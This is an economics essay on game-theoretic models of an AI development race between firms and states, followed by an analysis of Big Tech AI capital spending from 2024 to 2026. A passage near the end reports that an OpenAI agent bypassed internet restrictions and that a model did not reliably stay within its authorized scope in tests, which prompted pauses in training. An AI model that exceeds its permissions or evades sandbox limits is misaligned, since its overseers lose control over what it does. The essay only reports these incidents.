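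A safety threshold X represents the state of safety research, or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm, and D is the frontier's distance above X.

A disaster can happen only while D is positive. It can then happen at any moment, with a hazard rate λ that may rise with D. If λ is 0.03, a disaster that has not yet happened arrives at a rate of 3 per cent a year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Existing capability creates danger as well as new development, so if both firms pause while D is positive, they remain at risk until safety catches up.

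Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB) a year. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, where α is the larger. The firm maximizes

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − Λ) e^(αA − βB) dt

Here r is the discount rate and Λ is the hazard accumulated up to time t, so e^(−Λ) is the chance that no disaster has happened yet. Fudenberg and Koh assume that r exceeds α − β, because otherwise two firms that raced forever without a disaster would have profits of infinite value.

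This objective has no term like Richardson's fatigue or Brito's lost consumption. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is fear of the disaster. Capability never settles at a fixed level, because even careful firms keep developing at speed g forever. A runaway here therefore means a frontier that keeps moving further above the safety threshold.

### Two ways to play

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two pairs of rules. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever has happened.

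In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader chooses its best reply to a racing follower, which may be to race to a certain distance above the safety threshold and then pause until its rival or the threshold catches up. Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold. Once they reach it, they develop at speed g, so that the frontier rises as fast as the threshold. If they are moderately far above it, they pause, and if they are very far above it, they race.

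Both profiles are feedback rules that depend on the two capabilities and the safety threshold. As in Fearon's model, the test is whether each profile is Markov perfect.

### What both firms gain by slowing together

Suppose that α − β is 0.05, g is 0.4, r is 0.10, and the hazard is λ at every distance above the threshold. Both firms start level with each other and with safety.

If both pace, profits grow at 0.4 × 0.05 = 2 per cent a year without risk. Each firm's future profits are then worth

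P = 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 5 per cent a year but may end at any time, and the firm is worth

R = 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ)

The two are equal when λ is 0.03. At that value, racing adds three percentage points a year to both profit growth and the hazard, and these effects cancel for a firm that counts only profits. In general, the two are equal when λ = (1 − g)(α − β), which does not depend on the discount rate.

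The two paths differ greatly for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.03, racing has a 26 per cent chance of causing disaster within ten years and a 78 per cent chance within fifty, while pacing carries no risk. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

### Why a hazard of 0.03 does not end the race

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.03. Below that, racing is worth more than 12.5, and a firm can secure that value whatever its rival does. No rival can develop faster than a racing firm, so the racing firm sets the frontier and faces the same hazard as if both raced. It also earns at least as much as in that case, since its rival may be slower. A plan to pace forever from a level start therefore fails when the hazard is below 0.03.

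But racing also remains an equilibrium when the hazard is somewhat above 0.03, because comparing P with R assumes that both firms change speed together, and each firm controls only its own speed. Let α be 0.10 and β be 0.05. When both firms slow from 1 to 0.4, each loses six percentage points of profit growth from its own slower progress and regains three from its rival's. A firm that slows alone loses six and regains none, so it benefits only if slowing avoids a hazard of more than 0.06, or (1 − g)α in general.

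A firm must also be ahead for slowing down unilaterally to reduce the hazard. If it is level with a rival that keeps racing, the rival sets the frontier and the danger is unchanged. A leader can keep the frontier at the safety threshold, but only until its rival catches up.

The example therefore has three ranges of risk. The table again gives the value of racing as a multiple of current yearly profit, compared with 12.5 for pacing.

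| Hazard | Equilibria among the two profiles | Example | Value of racing | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Racing only | 0.02 | 14.3 | 18% |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | Racing and pacing | 0.05 | 10.0 | 39% |
| Above 0.06 | Pacing only | 0.07 | 8.3 | 50% |

In the lowest range, both firms prefer the race. Only outsiders, or firms that cared about outsiders, would want it to stop.

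In the middle range, each firm would be worth a quarter more at a hazard of 0.05 if both paced, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that always races. Per unit of the firm's initial profit rate, holding back until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, and racing at once is worth 0.3448.

Above 0.06, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium because a leader would gain by slowing for a while. The theorem covers only the two profiles, so other equilibria with some racing may exist. Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster that holds in every equilibrium, including those in which firms remember the past. The bound applies when safety advances at more than half the maximum speed and the discount rate exceeds α, so it does not cover this example.

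### Starting too late

An equilibrium in pacing rules does not guarantee that the firms will ever pace. At a hazard of 0.05, two firms at the same level above the threshold pause only if they are within about 1.5 units of it, a distance that safety would cover in 3.7 years. If they are further above, they race forever, because a long pause would leave them exposed to the danger of their existing systems while their profits did not grow.

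A large lead has a similar effect. A leader on the safety threshold lets its rival catch up if the lead is less than about seven years of racing. If the lead is larger, the leader prefers to race, because the rival closes the gap by only 0.6 units a year and would take more than twelve years to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh reduce a hazard that grows with distance to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.03 if the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 0.3 percentage points with each year of racing, and 0.06 if it rises by about 0.9 points a year. Between these rates of increase, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

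In this case, patience favours pacing, because a patient firm gives more weight to the high hazards late in the race. In Brito's model, by contrast, patience led governments to buy more weapons. Faster safety research also favours pacing, since firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.03 and 0.06 to 0.01 and 0.02. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability. Firms that race then move away from the threshold very slowly, so the danger takes a long time to build up.

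Two firms that remember past actions could agree to pause and threaten to race forever after any breach. In the example, this sustains cooperation only at hazards of 0.03 or more, the same threshold as without memory. The threat is credible at hazards up to 0.06 because racing is itself an equilibrium there.

Memory can also support cooperation that is less safe than pacing. If r + λ is below α and the hazard is in the middle range, then in one equilibrium the firms take long turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. A discount rate of 0.06 and a hazard of 0.035 would meet these conditions. Two firms that coordinated well might therefore choose an arrangement that leaves the public in danger.

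### What happens when firms hide their progress

So far, each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. In practice, a company uses new AI models internally before it releases them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival.

Suppose that both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. After L years, its rival sees the first sign of faster progress and starts to race as well. By then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead because neither firm can exceed full speed. Counting from the moment when its extra capability first reaches the market, cheating is worth

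∫₀^L e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first integral covers the years in which the rival's deployed systems still reflect its slow pace. The second covers the open race that follows, and the factor in front of it represents the lasting benefit of the lead. With a lag of two years, this factor raises the cheat's profits by about 6 per cent for as long as both firms survive.

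Pacing is sustainable only if cheating is worth no more than 12.5. When α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, this limit gives a maximum lag for each hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | none |
| 0.031 | about 5 months |
| 0.035 | 2.2 years |
| 0.04 | 4.8 years |
| 0.05 | 12.5 years |
| 0.06 or more | any |

When the gain from pacing is small, a few months of secrecy are enough to eliminate it. At a hazard of 0.06 or more, a firm would have no reason to cheat even if its rival never responded, because the six points of extra growth would not outweigh the danger.

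Secrecy can also turn the firms' coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. When they can see each other and the hazard is 0.035, each firm does best to pace if it expects the other to pace. If they see each other with a three-year lag, each does better to race whatever it expects the other to do, though both would be better off pacing, so assurances alone will not solve the problem. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, and suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, inside the company. As with the monitoring of weapons in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, each side restrains itself because it knows that the other will see what it does and respond.

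The assumption that a model is harmless until release is doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh cite a METR report on the risks from AI agents that companies deploy internally. If hidden models are dangerous, a developer that cheats faces the hazard before it earns anything from its new capability. This makes cheating less attractive, but it also exposes the rival to a danger it cannot see.

### Free development and fixed safety

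The model assumes that development costs nothing, which makes pacing look worse relative to racing. Suppose instead that development at full speed uses up a fifth of a firm's profit, and slower development proportionately less. Racing firms then keep 80 per cent of their profits and pacing firms keep 92 per cent. The hazard at which joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same falls from 0.03 to about 0.02. The effect could be larger for leading AI companies because they spend so heavily on development, though a company that has already paid for its computers saves less by slowing down.

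The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed, g, matters more, and it could bias the result in either direction. If a slower race frees researchers to work on safety, g rises when firms pace. If researchers can study a danger only in systems advanced enough to show it, g may fall. The hazard at which the two paths are equal drops to 0.02 if pacing raises g from 0.4 to 0.6, and rises to 0.04 if pacing lowers g to 0.2.

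In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh class this as a static game, in which each firm decides only once, so it can't watch its rivals and respond.

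Nothing in the game stops the race. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, is that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

As an invented example, suppose a rival is certain to build AGI, with a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 60. A firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −40. If joining gives it an even chance of winning and leaves the risk unchanged, its expected payoff from joining is 0.5 × 0.6 × 60 − 40 = −22. It therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

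In this model, the race slows if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, because its competitors then slow down too. Policy can also slow the race by changing the number of firms or their resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they also make it safer, since firms put some of the extra resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few competitors. Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot produce this result, because its firms have no way to invest in safety.

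### More firms and different beliefs

A third firm would make coordination harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. Suppose each of a firm's two rivals lowers its profit as much as the single rival did. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, three firms that race together gain nothing from their progress, so all of them prefer to pace at any positive hazard. But a leader that slows while the others race gives up six points of growth. By this reckoning, the range of hazards in which racing can persist against everyone's interest widens from 0.03–0.06 to 0–0.06. Each firm would also have one more competitor to monitor.

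Disagreement about the risk could be harder to overcome than the number of firms. Both firms in the model know the hazard and where the safety threshold lies, which no one knows for AI at present. Suppose instead that one firm believes the hazard is 0.02 and the other believes it is 0.05. The first firm estimates that it is worth 14.3 if it races and 12.5 if it paces, so it races. The second firm wants both to pace, but slowing down while its rival races would not make it any safer. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to start the race, and an evaluator who accurately reports each firm's capabilities would not change that firm's estimate of the hazard.

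*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how harmful states believe a disaster would be. In its model, two states each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. The states know which of them is ahead and by how much, but neither can see the other's choice and respond to it. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of losing control, which would harm both states equally.

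C is the harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of a safe victory. In the version where the winner takes everything and even a small lead matters a lot, two evenly matched states both race if C is below about 1.6. Above that, a state pauses if its rival pauses, and above about 8.9, it pauses even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. In both models, this is because each side gives up less by pausing when the other also pauses.

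Uneven states can behave differently in the two models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if one state would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome they call subversion. The follower also races while the leader waits in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, but it can join the leader at a safe pace once it has drawn level. States in Roussel and colleagues' model cannot do this because they choose only once, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation.

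They also argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the first international summit on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has grown since 2023, but it does not show that either leading power puts C above 1.6. They also hold the value of winning constant, but governments may come to value victory more for the same reason that they fear the technology more. A RAND model that weighs the benefits of moving first against several kinds of risk suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

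### A stop that nobody can reverse

Roussel and colleagues credit a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as the first to formalize the AI race. The players in that model, and in most of its successors, decide only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms respond to each other, but each firm chooses only when to stop and cannot restart. The danger comes from developing new technology rather than owning it, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep their profits.

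If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, the race always ends by a definite point. This ceiling is the point at which, if an equally advanced rival has stopped, one more step would add no more to a firm's profits in percentage terms than it adds to the risk of losing them. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

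The race also lasts at least until the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. In one example, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their own technology, and the hazard rises with each advance. With one set of the paper's values, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units, so rivalry can prolong the race, but not indefinitely.

That changes when a firm learns late that the other has stopped. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels faster, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second, so the frontier may overshoot the ceiling.

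Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. They study a case in which each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

In this setting, at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for confirmation before it stops itself. The equilibrium then returns only when detection becomes faster still. In the September model, a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm can resume racing if its rival cheats, so it risks less by slowing down first.

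## AI capital spending from 2024 to 2026, read as reflex and as choice

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model develop AI at no cost, but real developers need data centres full of expensive chips. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on these. The growth in their spending looks like Richardson's runaway, and commentators often call it an arms race, but four companies that ignored each other could produce the same totals if each expected AI to be profitable.

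### What the companies spend

Capital spending buys assets that last for years, in this case mostly chips, servers and buildings. The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). At the end of April 2026, all four reported their first-quarter results within two minutes. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) put their plans for the year at up to $725 billion, a rise of 77 per cent. By the end of October, updated plans listed in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, were about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, a total of $720–740 billion.

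The growth rate is less certain than it looks, because the $725 billion adds up the top of each company's range. At the same time, the Journal expected a little over $670 billion and Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026) gave $650 billion, implying growth of 63 and 59 per cent respectively. Some of the extra money buys no extra computing power. Wallstreetcn's *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* (2026) attributes Amazon's $20 billion increase in July mainly to higher memory chip prices, and reports that Microsoft expected chip prices to add $25 billion to its spending. Without that $45 billion, growth to the October total of $740 billion would be 70 per cent instead of 80.

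Spending grew at a similar pace a year earlier. CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025) quotes an estimate that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent 88 per cent more in the third quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024.

Meta reports both its yearly spending and what it owns. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its annual results (Meta, 2026), and the June figure for what it owns comes from its half-year results (Meta, 2026).

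| | Capital spending | Property and equipment at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $39 billion | $121 billion |
| 2025 | $72 billion | $176 billion |
| 2026 | $135–145 billion (plan) | $226 billion (end of June) |

Meta's first plan for 2026, in January, was $115–135 billion.

### From spending to capacity

Richardson's equations describe stocks, and a stock can grow much more slowly than the spending that adds to it. In 2025 Meta's capital spending rose by 84 per cent and its property and equipment by 45 per cent. Its assets lost $18.6 billion of their value on paper that year through depreciation and amortization, or about an eighth of the average stock. This rate covers buildings as well as servers, so it probably understates how quickly the servers age.

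If, for illustration, computing equipment loses 20 per cent of its value a year as it ages while spending grows by 77 per cent, the stock is worth only about 1.3 years of current spending, and the companies bought more than half of it within the past year. If spending then levelled off, the stock would keep rising towards five years' worth, nearly four times as much. Flat spending would therefore not mean that the race had ended.

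Spending is also a poor measure of capacity in use. Cailianshe (2026), in *美股财报季后的思考*, reports a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that a finished data centre does not supply computing power at once and usually takes two years to start earning revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft took on nearly $900 billion of future commitments, some of which, such as power contracts, will never count as capital spending.

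### Two explanations with the same totals

A rise of 77 per cent a year is a growth rate of 0.57 in logarithms. To get this from Richardson's equations, let x be one company's stock of computing equipment and let each company react to the other three:

dx/dt = k × (the rivals' combined stock) − ax

If the four companies are the same size, their stocks grow at rate 3k − a. If fatigue, a, equals the ageing rate of 0.20, k must be about 0.26, so each company buys 26 cents' worth of equipment a year for every dollar's worth that each rival holds. Other values of a would fit just as well with a different k.

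A company that ignores its rivals might value an equipment stock of K dollars at V ln K a year. Each dollar of equipment costs it 25 cents a year, 5 in interest and 20 in depreciation. The company buys until the last dollar of equipment is worth 25 cents a year, so V/K = 0.25 and K = 4V. If V rises by 77 per cent a year because the company expects more from AI, its stock and spending grow at the same rate. This is the earlier budget model with the reaction to the rival set to zero, and it produces the same totals as Richardson's equations.

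Available finance could also set the pace of spending, but companies did not simply invest a fixed share of the cash they generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their cash from operations rose by 29 per cent on the year before while their capital spending doubled, so capital spending rose from about 66 per cent of that cash to 103 per cent. The companies cut share buybacks by 83 per cent and, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), issued $218 billion of bonds. A better version of the finance explanation would include outside money, but how much investors will lend depends on what they expect AI to earn, so this version is hard to separate from the explanation based on expected returns.

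There is stronger evidence that expected returns drive the spending. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from cloud services, which rent computing power to other businesses, rose by 39 per cent at Amazon, 48 per cent at Microsoft and 103 per cent at Google. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported growth of 82 per cent and credited "strong demand" for AI (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Meta's spending is harder to explain this way. The company has no comparable cloud business and its revenue grew by 26 per cent, yet it plans to roughly double its spending.

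Cloud demand may itself come from a race. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from these companies and compete with each other. If Anthropic rents more because OpenAI has, their rivalry can lead Amazon to build more even if Amazon responds only to its customers' orders.

### News about one company alone

Both explanations predict that all four companies will spend more when demand for AI rises. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need an event that affects a single company and leaves the others' customers, suppliers and finances unchanged, like the oil discovery in the example based on Canen and Ramsay.

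Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2026 offers a possible test of how rivals react. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion instead of the roughly $50 billion it had planned, and Yicai attributes the shortfall to late delivery of outside data-centre capacity. At a reaction coefficient of 0.26, each rival would respond by spending about $1.2 billion a year less. Alphabet and Meta publish their plans as ranges $10 billion wide, which are too wide to show such a response. The delay may also have left more chips for other buyers, which would raise their spending.

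Other events are flawed tests for different reasons. Alphabet raised its spending range by $15 billion on 22 July 2026. A week later, Meta raised the bottom of its own range by $5 billion and left the top unchanged. Meta may have been reacting to Alphabet, but both companies were also paying more for memory. A European Union fine of $5.2 billion is a cleaner shock, because it took cash from Alphabet and had no obvious effect on the other three companies. However, Alphabet didn't change its spending range after the fine, so the others had no change to react to.

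No published study seems to isolate how one of these companies responds to another. Some writers infer a race from large commitments made at about the same time. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, point to three commitments made within a single year: a three-year, $52 billion plan by China's Alibaba, an $8 billion Chinese national fund and a €20 billion European investment. These are evidence of shared enthusiasm, but any of the three might have been just as large without the others.

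### Signs of calculation

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Operations researchers have a standard formula for weighing these two costs. A company should add capacity until the probability of a shortage equals the cost of an idle unit divided by the sum of the costs of an idle unit and a missing unit.

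If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, and a missing unit costs a company 1.5 times as much as an idle one, the best capacity is 160. If a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, perhaps because disappointed customers would go to a rival and stay there, the best capacity is 180. A company can therefore choose deliberately while reacting to its rivals. Pichai's remark supports the view that Alphabet calculates, but it doesn't show how much its rivals affect the calculation.

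Meta's executives described a less orderly process in April 2026. Susan Li, its finance chief, said the company had underestimated how much computing power it needed, according to Financial Express. Business Standard quotes Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, as saying that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. Zuckerberg's remark might suggest a reflex, but a company that needs years to turn a building into revenue may have to start construction before it knows which product will use it. Li's explanation concerns Meta's own needs rather than its rivals. Because executives have reasons to present any spending as considered, their statements are weak evidence either way.

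The companies' response to tighter finance would be better evidence of whether their spending is reflex or choice. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November Bank of America survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a cut within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to raise capital spending. If the company with the highest borrowing costs cut its spending and the others carried on, this would suggest that each was weighing its own costs and returns. If the others also made cuts, although their borrowing costs had not risen and demand had not weakened, this would suggest that they were reacting to the first company.

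Shortages complicate both readings. Mint describes shortages of memory chips, power, fibre-optic cabling and land, and Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. Recorded spending may therefore reflect what a company could obtain rather than what it wanted. Shortages also give companies a reason to watch each other that Brito's model lacks, because in that model a country can always turn output into weapons. A company may order early because its rivals' orders would leave it without chips, even if it does not want to match their capacity.

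### Pausing training while the building continues

The clearest deliberate decisions of 2026 concern the pace of development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which the company restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests.

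These decisions followed problems with the companies' own systems, so a rule that tied each developer's pace only to its rival's progress would not have predicted them. But they are weak evidence about capital spending, because the companies that build most of the data centres did not slow down. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the four companies' spending at $207 billion in the latest quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier.

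Capacity and pace still affect each other. At the invented ageing rate of 20 per cent a year, $100 billion of equipment loses about $0.8 billion in value during a two-week pause, whether or not anyone uses it for training. The owner can recover some of this by using the machines to serve customers. A model that combined the two decisions would therefore need one variable for how much capacity a company has and another for how much of it goes into developing more capable systems.

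In the arms models a rival's weapons only harm a state, but a company can profit from a competitor's growth. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has begun to sell its AI chips to outside customers. A rival's new data centres may also lower the price of computing power and make it less attractive for a company to add its own, so the company could respond to a rival's expansion by building less.

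National totals can hide this difference. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's, but no government chose that figure. Governments can influence the competition in other ways. According to LaC News24, American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, though not remote access to computing power. Such a ban tightens the rival's constraint without adding to the American stock, and Richardson's equations have no term for it.

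### Growth equations and best replies

Recent work on AI and cyberattacks uses both equations for how capability grows and models that treat investment as a choice. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat the capabilities of attackers and defenders as stocks that evolve together. A defender who relies on detection has to regain its advantage as the attacker's capability rises, whereas removing a dangerous function altogether prevents attacks through that function at every future level of capability. If attackers' capability grew by 77 per cent a year, for instance, detection would have to improve at a similar pace to keep up, while the removed function would need no further spending.

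A modeller who fixes the growth rate in advance can show what each defence will eventually require, but not whether it would make the attacker invest more or give up. Nagaraj and Lee consider the attacker's choices in another chapter, where a system shared by many institutions becomes an attractive target. They describe their numbers as illustrative.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, derives both sides' investment from payoffs. The defender invests d in AI and the attacker a. In a simplified version of the model, with an even chance of a breach if neither invests, the chance of a breach is

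q = h/(h + 1 + δd)

Here h is the strength of the attack, which rises with the attacker's investment a, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defence, which falls with a. Reducing δ is worth more to the attacker when there are more units of defence.

To see how this affects the reaction function, let h be √(1 + a) and δ be 1/(1 + a). These forms and the following payoffs are illustrative. A breach costs the defender 400 and gains the attacker 50, and each unit of investment costs 1. The attacker's best investment is about 4 when the defender invests nothing, 12 when the defender invests 20, and 15 when the defender invests 80. By the time the defender invests 150, it has dropped to zero because attacking with AI is no longer worth the cost. No single reaction coefficient can describe an attacker that first responds to more defence by investing more and then stops investing. In equilibrium,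 the defender invests 80 and the attacker invests 15, with a 40 per cent chance of a breach.

Bono's argument that there is at most one such equilibrium contains a questionable step. It puts the defender's best reply into the attacker's payoff and then finds the attacker's best investment, which solves a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader. In the example, this leader invests only about 11 because it expects its investment to provoke more defence. Both games have a single solution in this example, but the step does not prove that the Nash equilibrium is unique in general.

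Bono assumes myopic adjustment to study how the race settles. The investments in the model are intensities of AI use, not sums of money. Applying the model to budgets would first require a rule for converting dollars into capability. The figures for AI capital spending raise the same problem.

### What a usable investment model would need

The objective has to include what a company expects to earn from capacity, what it would lose by having less than a rival, and what it gains when the rival is also a customer or an investment. Cloud revenue and signed contracts partly measure the expected earnings. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold contracts worth nearly $1.7 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much their managers think they would lose by falling behind.

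The constraint is easier to measure. Company accounts report cash flow, debt and share sales to the nearest million dollars, and the cost of borrowing reflects investors' demands. Limits on chips and power are harder to observe, and a modeller would need data on the amount, age and price of working equipment.

The companies learn each other's spending and plans every quarter, often on the same day. They know less about each other's commitments (Amazon had not disclosed its own by the end of July), and less still about how much of a rival's capacity goes into training new models. A modeller could reasonably assume that each company sees its rivals' spending with a three-month lag but does not see their progress.

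The rival's response has not been measured. Researchers could estimate it by recording in advance which events should affect only one company, then comparing the other companies' next spending plans with their previous ones. With a reaction coefficient of 0.26, the affected company's spending would have to differ from what the others expected by nearly $40 billion before the response exceeded the width of Alphabet's or Meta's published spending range. Microsoft's late data centres accounted for about an eighth of that amount.
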